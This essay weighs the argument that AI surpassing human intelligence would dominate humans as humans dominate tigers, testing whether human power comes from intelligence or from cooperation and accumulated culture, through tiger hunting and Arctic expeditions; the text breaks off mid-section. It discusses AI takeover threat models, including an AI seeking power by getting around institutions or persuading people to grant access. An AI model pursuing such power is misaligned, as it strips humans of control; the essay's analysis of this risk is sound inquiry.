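# Does human power over other animals come from individual intelligence or from cooperation, and what does the answer imply for AI?

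## The argument from human dominance and the two explanations of it

A common argument about AI starts from the fact that humans control what happens to most other large animals. According to this argument, humans have this power because they are more intelligent than other animals, so an AI more intelligent than humans would gain the same power over humans. Critics attribute human dominance to large-scale cooperation and knowledge built up over generations, rather than to individual intelligence. If they are right, a very intelligent machine might still gain power, but its intelligence alone would be a weaker reason to expect it.

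The physicist Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from AI, put the argument plainly: "humans control tigers not because we are stronger, but because we are smarter." The quotation site Quotewise credits him with the line, which appears in the institute's *The Top Myths About Advanced AI*. The passage responds to readers who doubt that a machine without a robot body could control anyone, and adds that if humans stop being the smartest on the planet, they might also lose control. Tegmark made the same comparison for Big Think, an online video outlet, but referred to muscles and claws instead of strength.

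Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, makes the argument with gorillas. In *Human Compatible* (2019) he recalls that the ancestors of gorillas accidentally gave rise to the lineage that led to humans, and that gorillas now have only the future humans allow them. His "gorilla problem" is "whether humans can maintain their supremacy and autonomy" alongside much more intelligent machines (quoted in a Cato Institute review). In 2015 the philosopher Nick Bostrom used chimpanzees to answer people who expected simply to switch off a dangerous AI. "Why haven't the chimpanzees flicked the off switch to humanity", he asked (quoted in AI Impacts' *Second species argument for AI x-risk*, 2024). He answered that humans foresee threats and plan around them, and that a superintelligence, meaning an AI that exceeds every human at almost every mental task, would do so better.

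Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) open their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) with a chapter titled *Humanity's Special Power*, by which they mean intelligence. *The Power of Intelligence*, an earlier MIRI essay by Yudkowsky, illustrates this power with a story. Predators with claws and prey with shells competed for ages, and neither side won. Then a soft animal with no armour, claws or venom appeared, and it eventually walked on the Moon.

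### The second-species argument

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, sets out the reasoning behind such remarks as an argument that AI poses an existential risk ("x-risk"). With its steps separated, it runs:

1. Humans dominate other species. Where people and other animals want the same land, people usually get it.
2. Humans dominate because their cognitive abilities are superior. (This is the premise in dispute.)
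3. If another "species" appears with cognitive abilities superior to those of humans, humans will lose control to it.
4. AI will become that species.

The conclusion is that humans will lose control over the future, and that the future will lose most of its value. The second part needs a further premise, since a powerful being could leave humans alone. For this reason, The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* separates two premises in Yudkowsky and Soares's book, that a superintelligence could destroy humanity and that it would want something that has this effect. The tiger and gorilla examples are relevant only to the first. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith likes the second-species argument as a short way to convey the worry, but calls it "very far from airtight logic".

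One weakness is that the evidence for premise 2 is a single case. *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*, a post on an online forum, looks for others and finds none. Chimpanzees are smarter than leopards and live in the same forests, but they do not control those forests, and leopards sometimes kill them. AI Impacts makes the same point with elephants, which are much more intelligent than moths but have not obviously dominated them. If dominance increased gradually with intelligence, we would expect the more intelligent non-human animals to show some of it. The forum post concludes that humans probably crossed some qualitative line, and that it is an open question whether there is another such line above humans.

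The AI researcher Richard Ngo's (2020) version of the argument avoids much of this trouble. Ngo wrote that AIs will become more capable than humans at "the types of tasks by which we maintain and exert that control". The wording leaves open what those tasks are. If they turn out to be organising large groups or preserving knowledge, the question is whether AI will be better than humans at them.

### What "intelligence" has to mean

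Premise 2 also depends on how broadly "cognitive" is defined. A calculator is better at arithmetic than any human, but it doesn't dominate anyone. Yudkowsky and Soares define intelligence very broadly. They write in *Isn't intelligence overrated?*, part of their book's online supplement, that they mean the property separating humans from mice, not the one separating "nerds from jocks". Charisma counts because it also comes from the brain. They define intelligence in *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, also in the supplement, as the work of predicting what will happen and steering events towards some outcome. A stock market is intelligent in one narrow domain under this definition, because it predicts short-term share prices better than any individual can.

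That definition suits their purpose, but it cannot settle where human power comes from. It covers stock markets, which consist of many people, so it does not distinguish one mind from a crowd. Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* objects that including steering in the definition assumes the conclusion, because anything that steers the world well enough has power over it by definition. An economist can understand markets without directing them. The objection is especially strong against premise 2, since "humans dominate because they steer best" comes close to saying that humans dominate because they dominate.

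Narrower terms help distinguish the possible causes of human dominance. *Individual intelligence* is what one mind can work out, learn and plan without help from others. *Cooperation* is many individuals acting together towards a result, including strangers who divide the work. *Social learning* is acquiring a skill or belief from others. *Cumulative culture* is the knowledge, tools and customs that people pass on through social learning and improve over generations until no one person could have invented them. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich and the psychologist Michael Muthukrishna use *collective brain* for a connected population viewed as a single unit that invents and remembers. Harvard Magazine's *What Makes Humans Smart?* (2023) describes Henrich's idea as a shared "cultural brain". *Power* is the ability to decide what happens to others and to the environment, even against resistance.

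### The cognitive niche

The scientific theory closest to Tegmark's line gives cooperation a larger role than his line does. In *The Cognitive Niche*, the psychologist Steven Pinker (2010) develops an idea that John Tooby and Irven DeVore proposed in 1987. Nearly everything an animal eats is part of another organism that has evolved defences such as speed, shells or poison. Other animals overcome these defences by evolving countermeasures, which takes many generations. Humans reason about cause and effect, so they can devise a trap, or a way of soaking the poison out of a root, within one lifetime. The organisms they eat can respond only by evolving. Pinker notes that prehistoric humans probably caused extinctions of large animals whenever they first entered an ecosystem.

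Pinker argues that reasoning, grammatical language and cooperation among non-relatives each made the other two more valuable. Someone who teaches fishing keeps the skill, unlike someone who gives away a fish. Sharing know-how therefore takes little from the giver and may greatly benefit the recipient, which are conditions that allow an exchange of favours between non-relatives to evolve. Language makes sharing even easier, since it can take only a few seconds of speech.

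Pinker's example is an armadillo hunt among the Yanomamö of the Amazon, as described by the anthropologist Napoleon Chagnon. The hunters recognise an occupied burrow by the insects at its mouth, smoke it with material from old termite nests, seal the other exits and listen at the ground for movement. Once, after they had dug several holes and found nothing, a hunter pushed a knotted vine down the burrow and twirled it so that his companions could hear where to dig. They reached the armadillo on the next attempt. The hunt took several people, who relied partly on inherited knowledge and partly, at least in Pinker's reading, on improvisation with the vine.

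### The cultural niche

Boyd, Richerson and Henrich (2011), in *The cultural niche*, reply that this account overrates what individuals can work out. They accept that the average human is probably smarter than the average chimpanzee, at least at planning, causal reasoning and understanding other minds, but say this is not enough to explain how humans came to live in almost every habitat on land. Chimpanzees solve problems that baffle monkeys, and monkeys easily outdo opossums, yet none of them spread as humans did. They argue that cognitive flexibility varies by degrees across species, whereas human cultural learning differs sharply even from that of our closest relatives.

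Both sides use the Inuit as an example. Pinker cites their parkas, kayaks and harpoons as triumphs of human technology over climate. Boyd and colleagues describe the same equipment to show how much nobody could invent alone. A powerful bow normally requires a long piece of dense, elastic wood, but the Central Inuit had only driftwood, horn and antler. They made short, recurved bows and lashed a web of sinew along the back, where the bow stretches, because sinew resists stretching.

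Pinker accepts that people learn such things from each other. He thinks that language lets people build on earlier discoveries, and that it is superfluous to give a primary role to "cultural evolution (other than what we call 'history')". The two sides disagree about what learning from others adds. Advocates of the cognitive niche tend to say that it saves effort, because many people can easily copy what one person worked hard to discover. Boyd and colleagues respond with a result from evolutionary models. Suppose that the right behaviour for the local environment gives a benefit of *b*, and that the effort of working it out alone reduces this benefit by *c*. A learner then gets *b − c*. An imitator avoids that effort but acquires the right behaviour only with probability *p*, and so gets *pb* on average. While imitators are few, they mostly copy learners, so *p* is high and imitation spreads.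 As it spreads, imitators increasingly copy other imitators, whose behaviour may be out of date because the environment changes, and *p* falls. Imitation stops spreading when *pb = b − c*. At that point everyone does only as well as in a population without imitators, so imitation has not made the species better at adapting.

Copying therefore has to do more than save effort, and Boyd and colleagues describe three ways it can. First, people can learn for themselves when the evidence is clear and copy when it is not. Second, they can start from a tool that already works and improve it slightly, which is far easier than designing one from nothing. They can then pass the improvement on, so it isn't lost when they die. Third, they can copy whoever is most successful without knowing why that person succeeds. Someone who copies the shape of a bow from the best bowyer and the sinew plaiting from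 the best hunter in the next village may end up with a better bow than either of theirs, without anyone having invented anything.

The history of the Greenland kayak keel shows how much luck this process can involve. In 1824 a prominent hunter, Jens Reimer, wanted to steady his kayak so that he could shoot from it, and he fixed a wooden plate to the stern in imitation of European ships' rudders. It worked badly. Younger hunters copied it anyway, but their versions were crude, and they hid them below the waterline out of embarrassment. The plates did steady the kayak there, and fifty years of small changes produced the modern keel. Individual intelligence contributed, since Reimer's reasoning started the process, but he did not design the modern keel.

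The theories make different predictions about whether people understand the tools and practices they use. If people adopt tools because someone worked out why they are useful, they should often learn that explanation along with the tool. If useful practices come mainly from selective copying, people should often follow them without knowing why they are good. Fijian food taboos fit the second prediction. They keep pregnant and nursing women away from fish that carry dangerous toxins, but the women who share these taboos give quite different reasons for them. This is good evidence that useful knowledge can spread without understanding. It does not establish how much of human technology arose in that way, and some of it, such as the knotted vine, did not.

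Genetic evidence may not settle the question either. Pinker predicts that many genes affecting intelligence, language and sociality will show signs of natural selection. But Boyd and colleagues also expect selection for larger brains, because they can store more of a growing stock of useful knowledge. Henrich told Harvard Magazine that human cultural capacities are a "specialized product of natural selection", not a by-product of intelligence.

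*The cultural niche* mainly explains why humans can live almost anywhere. That differs from having power over other species, since rats also live in a great many places. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Concept 3* goes further and says that humans became dominant through cultural innovations and their transmission, "not through their individual intelligence". This is an additional inference, though a plausible one, because the weapons and farming methods with which people displaced other animals are products of cumulative culture.

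### Cooperation among strangers

The historian Yuval Noah Harari instead argues in *Sapiens*, which appeared in English in 2014, that humans rule the world because they alone can cooperate flexibly in very large numbers. Ants and bees cooperate in large numbers, but rigidly and mostly with close relatives. Chimpanzees are more flexible, but only with the few others they know well. Humans can work with millions of strangers because they believe in the same gods, nations, companies and money, which exist only because people believe in them. Farnam Street, summarising the book, notes that early humans were not at the top of the food chain, so Harari has to explain how they later got there.

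People often confuse the claim that cooperation explains human dominance with the claim that accumulated culture does. Strangers can cooperate to pass buckets to a fire without using any technique that took generations to develop. A pregnant woman in Fiji who avoids a toxic fish benefits from knowledge inherited over generations, even if she coordinates with no one. The economic historian Brad DeLong lists the two as separate factors in human success, calling knowledge that compounds across generations "time-binding" and large-scale cooperation beyond kin "hypersociality".

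In human history, cooperation and accumulated knowledge have reinforced each other. The Foundation for American Innovation's *How did human civilization get off the ground* reports that Boyd and Richerson think large-scale cooperation itself arose "by adding a cultural system of inheritance to a genetic one". The shared beliefs in Harari's account also have to pass from one person to the next. AI could have either one without the other. A single system could absorb much of what humanity has written down without cooperating with anybody. Thousands of AI agents could also coordinate closely and add nothing to what is already known.

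### Three comparisons

People arguing about intelligence and power often change which two things they are comparing without saying so. One participant in the forum discussion of *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* complains that people treat "as intelligent as a modern educated human", "as intelligent as humanity" and "as intelligent as a random human from history" as the same.

Tegmark's sentence compares humans with tigers. The two species differ in both brains and culture, so human control of tigers cannot show which difference is responsible. The lone-person objection, that one human without tools or companions does not dominate a tiger, is meant to separate the two by keeping the brain and removing the rest.

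Comparing modern people with Stone Age people holds the species fixed. Stewart-Williams, in *How Culture Makes Us Smarter*, observes that the height of chimpanzee culture ten thousand years ago was fishing for termites with twigs, and that it still is, while humans went from stone tools to spacecraft in less time than that. Inborn human ability probably changed little over those years, so most of the gain must have come from accumulated knowledge and larger, better organised societies. This complicates the argument of Yudkowsky and Soares, who list walking on the Moon among the powers that separate human brains from mouse brains, because people in 8000 BC could not reach the Moon either. They could fairly answer that mice had the same ten thousand years and made no comparable progress. Human brains were necessary for the Moon landing, but for most of human existence they were not sufficient.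 Culture also improves individual thinking. For example, most people can learn arithmetic with Arabic numerals, though very few could have invented them.

Comparing two living people is a different case, because they belong to the same species and can draw on much the same knowledge. Much of one person's power over others depends on other people agreeing to honour it. *Intelligence as Privilege Escalation*, another forum essay, calls this "keyholder" power. A billionaire can move money because banks respond to his signature, and a cleverer person without that signature cannot. The essay takes it as uncontroversial that the most politically powerful people are not the most intelligent. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that nerds do not run the world, but reply that their claim was never about such small differences in intelligence. The comparison between people still bears on AI in a way that the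 comparison with tigers does not, because humans rose over other animals without bank accounts, offices or laws in the way, while an AI seeking power today would have to get around them or persuade someone to give it access.

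## People and tigers

A person alone and unarmed has no control over a tiger, but a government can largely decide whether its country has wild tigers at all. Between these extremes, people gain weapons, skills learned from others, companions and institutions. Adding these one at a time gives some idea of what each contributes.

### A person alone

In its strongest form, the lone-person objection applies even to geniuses. If the most intelligent person who ever lived were alone and unarmed in a forest with a hungry tiger, that intelligence would be almost useless. The things that might help, such as a spear or knowledge of how tigers hunt, come mostly from other people. If even the greatest human intelligence does not give one person power over a tiger, human control of tigers is poor evidence that a more intelligent machine would gain power over humans.

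Katja Grace of AI Impacts supports this view in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022) by imagining Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, and Bob, an average person in modern America. Alice might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the ocean. Bob's power comes from discoveries that people shared and accumulated, and from coordination on a scale unknown to Alice. Grace writes that human-level intelligence by itself achieves a "piece of rope after millions of lifetimes." She allows that one might trace all of Bob's advantages to innovation, and so to intelligence and communication, but not to Bob's own intelligence.

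In Frontline, an Indian magazine, the biologist A. J. T. Johnsingh describes the tiger as more than twice the size of a person, with eight claws on its forefeet and four canine teeth, each two to three inches long. An unarmed person who meets a tiger will probably survive, but only because the tiger usually leaves. Johnsingh once came within five metres of a large male and turned to warn his assistants, and when he turned back it had gone. The hunter Jim Corbett (1944), in *Man-Eaters of Kumaon*, recalls sleeping in the forest as a boy, with a small fire and a gun held together by brass wire, while tigers called nearby. He believed that tigers almost never hunt people unless wounds or old age keep them from catching their usual prey.

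A person with a spear has a tool and usually relies on skills learned from others, since few people work out for themselves how to make and use a good spear. The spear keeps the tiger's claws a little further away, but the tiger probably still wins most fights. Johnsingh doubts the stories in which one man kills a tiger with a knife or a sword.

A group with spears is much more dangerous to a tiger. In Wayanad, in the hills of southern India, hunters used to surround a tiger with nets and spear it inside the ring. Each hunter relied on the others to stay in place, because a gap in the ring would have let the tiger out. A group like this could usually kill a tiger, but spears did not give people control of the species. Farmers and hunters lived beside tigers in Asia for thousands of years, and Frontline suggests that every subspecies was still doing well about two hundred years ago.

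### The Champawat tigress

Rifles did not immediately make people safe from tigers either. In 1907 Corbett shot a tigress near Champawat in Kumaon, a hill district of northern India, after she had reportedly killed 436 people. By Corbett's account, she killed 200 in Nepal before armed men drove her over the border, then 234 in Kumaon over four years, and two more after he agreed to hunt her. The total is approximate. The Nepalese figure is a round number, Smithsonian magazine's *Tigers at the Gate* gives 235 for India, and Corbett knew of deaths that people had wrongly blamed on tigers and leopards.

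During those four years the government offered rewards, hired special hunters and sent parties of Gurkha soldiers, but a state with rifles failed to stop one injured tiger. When Corbett examined her body, he found that an old gunshot wound had broken two of her canine teeth. He concluded that this injury had made her start hunting people.

Numbers alone didn't stop her either. After she took a woman who was cutting oak leaves, the villagers of Pali set out to rescue the victim with drums, metal pots and one gun. A roar from the bushes sent them all running home. They went back three times, and on the last attempt the man with the gun fired into the air because he feared a wounded tigress would kill him. When Corbett arrived, the fifty or so inhabitants had not gone beyond their doorsteps for five days and were running out of food. On the road to Champawat, twenty men had huddled together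 while the tigress carried a living woman past them, fifty yards away. The men then joined a party of fifty or sixty, several with guns, that followed the trail and brought back the woman's body.

Corbett had a good rifle and great skill at reading tracks, but he too failed when he hunted alone. He sat up one night by the road at Pali and saw nothing. He searched the surrounding forest for days. After the last killing he followed the tigress for more than four hours over broken rocks, close enough to hear her growl, without seeing her. His rifle did help the villagers, who harvested five large fields in a day while he stood guard.

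Corbett finally succeeded with a drive. He studied the ground and saw that the hills formed a bowl with a narrow gorge as its exit. If enough people made a noise along the ridge, the tigress would probably run for the gorge, where he could wait for her. The tahsildar, the local revenue official, collected 298 men by midday. To recruit them, he promised ammunition and let it be known that he would overlook unlicensed guns.

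The men started the drive before the signal, shooting and shouting while Corbett was still running downhill to his place. The tigress appeared, but the tahsildar fired at her too early and she turned back into cover. She then broke out again and came straight for the gorge. Corbett hit her twice but used up the only three cartridges he had brought. He ran to fetch the tahsildar's shotgun, which had a gap between the barrels and the breech, and fired at her mouth from twenty feet. The shot hit her paw instead, but she was already dying and fell.

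One man made the plan, but it depended on 298 others and on an official they were willing to follow. Generations of gunmakers had produced the rifle. It is hard to know how far to generalise from a single hunt that involved so much luck, but the earlier failures are informative, because those attempts had used the rifle or the crowd but not both.

### The reply to the lone-person objection

Defenders of Tegmark's comparison can answer that the rifle and the drive are products of minds that tigers lack. A tiger could not have used Corbett's rifle or planned the drive, and three hundred tigers could not have lined a ridge on instruction. An argument that intelligence is no help to a person without tools or companions leaves out most of what human intelligence produces.

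The objection also understates the value of intelligence because it begins when the tiger is already close, and planning is most useful before that. Corbett contributed most to the tigress's death the evening before she died, when he was nowhere near her. Some plans require no strength and hardly any equipment. In the Sundarbans, the mangrove forests of the Bengal coast, people once wore masks with human eyes on the backs of their heads, because tigers tend to avoid eye contact and attack from behind.

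The reply is right that human minds were necessary, but it changes the meaning of "smarter". Thousands of people contributed ideas to the rifle, most of them dead by 1907, and none of them could have produced it from nothing alone. There is also no sign that Corbett succeeded because he was more intelligent than the hunters who had failed. The tiger example therefore supports the claim that a species needs minds something like ours to dominate as humans do. It is much weaker evidence that one mind gains power in proportion to its intelligence, which is the claim at issue in the lone-person objection.

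### Governments and tigers

Killing one particular tigress took years, but reducing the species was in some ways easier because hunters could kill any tiger they found. Colonial officials in India paid bounties for dead tigers, and sportsmen shot many more for pleasure. Frontline cites the historian Mahesh Rangarajan's estimate that hunters killed 80,000 tigers in India between 1875 and 1925. In China under Mao Zedong, people killed another 4,000 to 5,000 as pests.

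Other people destroyed tigers without ever meeting one, by clearing forest for farms and shooting the deer and wild cattle that tigers eat. The biologist John Seidensticker studied the Javan tiger before it died out in the 1980s, and concluded that the main cause was the loss of its large prey. The Bali tiger was extinct by the 1940s and the Caspian tiger by the 1970s. *Bringing the Tiger Back from the Brink*, a 2010 paper, blames overhunting of tigers and their prey in most countries and treats habitat loss as important locally. At this stage people clearly win. They have added institutions and markets, through which bounties, rifle manufacturing and farming can all harm tigers without anyone coordinating them.

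Estimates of tiger numbers are rough for the start of the decline and disputed for the end. Frontline calls the usual figure of 100,000 tigers worldwide in the early twentieth century a "guestimate". E. P. Gee, a tea planter who studied wildlife, gave the estimate of 40,000 for India in 1900. Global Geneva's *Too tall tiger tales* puts India's tigers at 2,500 in 1969 and 1,827 in 1972. The world total was about 3,200 in 2010, according to Observador's *73% das espécies em declínio, mas WWF vê esperança* (2026), a report on the latest wildlife survey by the conservation organisation WWF. WWF-Australia's *Through Our Eyes* gives a world total of 5,771 for 2025.

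Nearly two-thirds of those tigers live in India, whose official figure was still 3,682 in July 2026 (Organiser, *India leads global tiger conservation with 3,682 tigers*, 2026). Surveyors finished a new national count in May, but the government had not released it by 9 October (Khanna, *Karnataka’s tiger count nears 700, up from 563*, 2026). Nepal's count rose from 121 in 2010 to 429 (WWF, *Wild tiger population more than triples in Nepal*).

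Some specialists distrust these totals. The tiger biologist Ullas Karanth said that many of the numbers behind the 2016 world count came from footprints or "simple guesswork" (quoted in Discover Wildlife's *Tiger numbers divide experts*). Even the organisations that published the count attributed part of the increase since 2010 to better surveys. Gopalaswamy (2022) warns of "political populations", wildlife trends that governments or other interested parties claim without good evidence. The current total may also be lower than WWF's figure. In Panthera's *New IUCN Assessment Finds Hope for Tiger Recovery Despite Critical Depletion*, the assessment's lead author estimates that suitable land could hold over 25,000 tigers, more than five times the number now living, which implies about 5,000 today. These disagreements don't cast doubt on the twentieth-century collapse, because it was far larger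 than any of them.

The recent recovery is just as much a result of human power. India banned tiger shooting, and in 1973 it launched Project Tiger, a programme of reserves that Prime Minister Indira Gandhi supported. *Tiger recovery amid people and poverty* (Jhala, 2025) found that the area with tigers in India had grown by 30 per cent in two decades, to about 138,200 square kilometres, which tigers share with some 60 million people. Tigers kill about 35 people a year in India, according to Jhala (quoted in Pesquisa FAPESP), and Indians mostly tolerate these deaths. When a tiger in the Nilgiri hills killed three people in the winter of 2013–14, a state task force shot it within weeks, whereas the Champawat tigress had survived for years after she began killing people.

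At this final stage, tigers gain land and grow in number, but people still decide what happens to them. Panthera reports that without continued conservation, tigers could disappear from up to eight more of the regions in the assessment. Protecting tigers also seems to take more cooperation than killing them. Jhala found that tigers were missing or had died out in places with armed conflict, poverty and extensive changes in land use. But poachers around Corbett Tiger Reserve need little more than steel traps and a buyer, and a single gang there confessed to killing 20 to 30 tigers a year, according to Frontline.

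Not everyone who lives near tigers shares this power. By the time Johnsingh wrote, the authorities had moved 155 villages out of India's tiger reserves. In 2013, after a tiger killed three people at Bandipur, a crowd of nearly a thousand damaged Forest Department property. Governments and humanity as a whole control tigers, but the villagers at Bandipur could neither legally shoot the tiger nor make officials shoot it quickly.

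### Ants, orangutans and elephants

Other animals offer a rough test of each factor alone. Ants cooperate in enormous numbers without anything like human intelligence. Leafcutter ants grow fungus for food in colonies of several million, and one supercolony of Argentine ants runs for thousands of kilometres along the coasts of southern Europe. Ants have a large effect on soils and on other insects, but they do not control what happens to tigers or people. They also cannot work out a response to a new kind of threat. Householders kill whole nests with slow poison in sweet bait, which spreads because the workers cooperate by carrying food home and sharing it with the queen.

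Orangutans are close to the opposite case. They are clever, and some wild populations use sticks to get at seeds and honey, but adults spend most of their time alone or with dependent young. They have no power over the people who clear their forests. They are an imperfect test of intelligence alone, because they are less intelligent than humans and their young learn a great deal from their mothers. No known species has human intelligence without cooperation. Perhaps none could evolve, if large brains are an advantage mainly to animals that learn from each other.

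Elephants are intelligent, and they live in families in which the young can learn from experienced adults. Yet, as Grace points out, elephants do not rule gnats, and they have no obviously greater control over the environment than gnats do. A supporter of the second-species argument can reasonably reply that elephants lack some ability that only humans have, such as language or long-range planning. But then the argument depends on that ability, not on a general ranking of animals by intelligence.

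Human power over an animal also depends on how that animal lives. People have sprayed gnats in great numbers without getting rid of them. Tigers are far easier to dominate because they are few and need a lot of land. Frontline estimates that a habitat with ten tigers, and the other predators that live alongside them, needs 7,000 to 10,000 deer-sized animals. People can therefore defeat tigers by taking their land or prey. If human power over animals is a guide to AI, it matters that people are more like tigers than gnats, because they also breed slowly and need farmland, water and energy.

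### Why the credit may not divide

We cannot say how much of human power comes from intelligence and how much from cooperation, for a reason the geneticist Richard Lewontin explained in 1974. His paper, *The Analysis of Variance and the Analysis of Causes*, was about attempts to work out how much of a human trait is due to genes and how much to environment. Lewontin gave the example of two men building a wall. If both lay bricks, we can count the bricks each man laid, but if one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, no measurement will show how much of the wall is due to each.

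Suppose, for example, that power equals intelligence multiplied by cooperation, with accumulated knowledge counted as part of cooperation. An ordinary animal scores 1 on both and humans score 10 on both, so the animal has a power of 1 and humans have 100. If either human score falls to 1, human power falls to 10, a loss of 90 per cent. Intelligence and cooperation therefore each seem responsible for 90 per cent of human power, which can't be right because the shares add up to 180 per cent.

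Raising the factors one at a time doesn't show how much each contributes, because the result depends on the order. If we start from the animal and raise intelligence to 10, power grows by 9 units, and raising cooperation then adds 90. In the reverse order, cooperation adds 9 and intelligence adds 90. Whichever factor rises last appears to account for nearly all of the gain. This may explain part of the dispute about humans, since large brains came long before cities and rifles. Someone who looks at the last ten thousand years sees knowledge and organisation change just before human power grows, and naturally credits them.

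If power were the sum of the two scores, the problem would disappear, because the animal would have 2, humans would have 20, and each factor would add 9 in either order. Taking logarithms can also turn the product into a sum, but each factor then accounts for exactly half of the increase in the logarithm of power, not the increase in power itself.

No one has measured human power in such units, and causes can combine in ways other than multiplication. But in the Kumaon hunt, they seem to have combined more like a product than a sum. Corbett's rifle and tracking achieved little without the beaters, and crowds had recovered a body but never killed the tigress.

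Lewontin distinguished this question from the answerable one of how much of the *difference* among a given set of cases comes from differences in one factor. The answer applies only to those cases. For example, nearly all the difference in power between Stone Age and modern people comes from knowledge and organisation, but most of the difference in success among hunters with identical rifles in the same forest might come from individual skill. We couldn't use either result to predict what happens when a factor moves outside the range studied.

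One can still ask whether humans could have become dominant without intelligence or without cooperation, and the evidence from tigers suggests that both were necessary. One can also ask what happens if one factor increases while the other stays fixed. In the example, doubling intelligence from 10 to 20 adds 100 units of power when cooperation is 10, but only 10 units when cooperation is 1. On this model, more intelligence is most useful to someone who already has access to other people and their knowledge. But intelligence and cooperation may combine more like bricks and mortar, where doubling the mortar without adding bricks does not double the height of the wall. In that case, extra intelligence would soon stop helping unless cooperation also increased.

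We cannot tell from tiger hunting which model is closer to the truth, because no tiger hunter has been far outside the normal human range of intelligence. A Corbett with twice the intelligence might have organised a drive sooner or brought more than three cartridges, but he would still have needed the 298 men.

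## Explorers who died where local people lived

The tiger examples counted accumulated knowledge as part of cooperation. Expeditions that failed in unfamiliar places help separate the two, because their members were intelligent, well equipped and used to working together, but did not know what local people knew. Boyd and colleagues call these cases the "lost European explorer experiment" and use them as evidence for the cultural niche.

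### Franklin's crews

In May 1845, Sir John Franklin left England with two Royal Navy ships, *Erebus* and *Terror*, to find a sea route through the Arctic from the Atlantic to the Pacific. He had already led two overland expeditions in Arctic Canada. The ships carried steam engines, a heating system, over a thousand books and food for three years. Five men went home from Greenland, leaving 129.

Three of the men died during the first winter. In September 1846 ice trapped the ships off the north-west coast of King William Island, and they stayed trapped through the following summer. Franklin died in June 1847. By April 1848 another 20 men were dead, and the remaining 105 abandoned the ships. Led by Francis Crozier, they set out to walk 400 kilometres to the Back River on the mainland. All of them died on the way. *Finding the dead* (Stenton, 2018) counts 35 places along the route where searchers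 have found remains.

The Netsilik, an Inuit people, had lived in this region for almost a thousand years. Their name for the island's main harbour, Uqsuqtuuq, means "lots of fat".

### What an Arctic winter requires

Average winter temperatures on the island are between −25 and −35 °C, so people there first need warm clothing. Boyd and colleagues describe how the Netsilik and their neighbours made theirs. The best skins came from caribou killed in autumn, when the fur is the right thickness, and the air inside each hair makes caribou fur warmer than seal or polar bear fur. Winter footwear had five layers. Women sewed with sinew thread and bone needles so fine that the thread filled the holes, and they used a double stitch to keep boots waterproof.

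Families wintered on the sea ice in snow houses about three metres high. The entrance tunnel lay below the level of the main room, which kept the heat in. Families hung skins inside the walls, which kept the snow near freezing while the air inside could reach 10 to 20 °C. Choosing the snow also took skill. In *The North West Passage* (1908), the Norwegian explorer Roald Amundsen describes a builder testing it with a long stick of reindeer horn. He thought the sense of touch this required took "many years' practice".

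There are no trees for firewood, so people burned seal fat in lamps they carved from soapstone, with moss for a wick. They also needed the lamps to melt ice for drinking water. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* of a book by Henrich explains that new sea ice is too salty to drink, so people had to recognise old sea ice, which has lost most of its salt, by its colour and texture.

The fat came from seals, which keep breathing holes open in the ice. Hunters worked in teams to watch as many holes as possible. Each man smelled his hole to check that a seal still used it, then felt the shape of the space below with a curved antler probe. He covered most of the opening with snow and laid a bit of down over the rest. Then he stood still in the dark, sometimes for hours, until the down moved, and struck with his harpoon. The harpoon's head came off in the seal but stayed tied to a line.

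Nobody could work all this out in one season, partly because the skills depend on each other. Without seal fat there is no heat, light or drinking water. To get the fat, a hunter needs a harpoon and the right clothes for waiting beside a seal's breathing hole. Someone who realises in January that he needs autumn caribou skins is months too late. Experimenting is also dangerous, since a wrong guess about thin ice can be fatal.

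The Netsilik avoided most of these experiments by learning as children. Amundsen wrote that their children shot small birds with little bows before they hunted larger game. *Children and innovation* quotes an observer who reported that Netsilik learning "proceeded exclusively through observation and imitation".

### Ross and Amundsen

Two other expeditions survived in the same region with Inuit help. *Why Ross Survived When Franklin Died* (Bayne, 2020) describes how John Ross and his nephew James took a party of 23 to the Arctic in 1829 and spent four winters there. About a hundred Inuit settled near their ship in January 1830. James spoke their language fluently, and the ship's carpenter greatly improved relations by making a wooden leg for a man whom a polar bear had maimed.

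The Rosses bought skin clothing for the crew and large amounts of fresh food, including 2,800 salmon in the summer of 1831. They lost contact with the Inuit that August but lived through two more winters, wearing the skins and trapping foxes by methods they had learned. They never mastered building snow houses, so they piled snow over frames of spars and canvas. Three men died, two of them from diseases they had brought from England. The party also had stores from an earlier shipwreck, so local knowledge doesn't fully explain their survival.

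Amundsen reached King William Island in 1903 with six companions. They stayed for almost two years in a harbour on the south-eastern corner, where they wore Inuit clothing, drove dog sleds and hunted seals, according to Princeton University Library's *Amundsen*. Library and Archives Canada's *Roald Amundsen Navigates the Northwest Passage* adds that he met ten groups of Inuit and learned to build igloos. One of his crew died of illness later in the voyage, according to the bookseller Blackwell's synopsis of his book, but the others completed the passage that Franklin had been looking for. Amundsen credited his success in reaching the South Pole in 1911 to what the Inuit had taught him, above all about eating fresh, fatty meat (Lougheed (2010), in *The Changing Landscape of Arctic Traditional Food*).

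### What the deaths are evidence for

Boyd and colleagues argue that Franklin's men were as good at improvising as the Inuit and had two years to do so, yet never learned to live in the Arctic. They conclude that intelligence was not enough without local knowledge.

The same evidence counts equally against cooperation as the sole explanation. Franklin's crews were a disciplined force with a division of labour, and after two winters in the ice the survivors still set out together, dragging heavy sledges. Many thousands of strangers in the navy, shipyards and food suppliers had cooperated to equip them. If people could dominate any environment just by working together in large numbers, the expedition should have done better than the small Netsilik camps.

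The men also had accumulated knowledge. They could navigate by the stars and run a steam engine, but they knew almost nothing about living off sea ice. In the earlier example, where power was intelligence multiplied by cooperation, local knowledge would have to be a third factor, and its value for Franklin's crews would be close to zero. Survival is a lesser achievement than power over other animals, but the two are closely related in the Arctic, because people there live by killing seals and caribou.

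### Burke, Wills and nardoo

In 1860 Robert O'Hara Burke and William John Wills set out from Melbourne to cross Australia. They almost reached the northern coast. When they and a third man, John King, returned to their depot at Cooper Creek in April 1861, the party waiting for them had left that morning. The three men were in the country of the Yandruwandha, who lived there without imported supplies.

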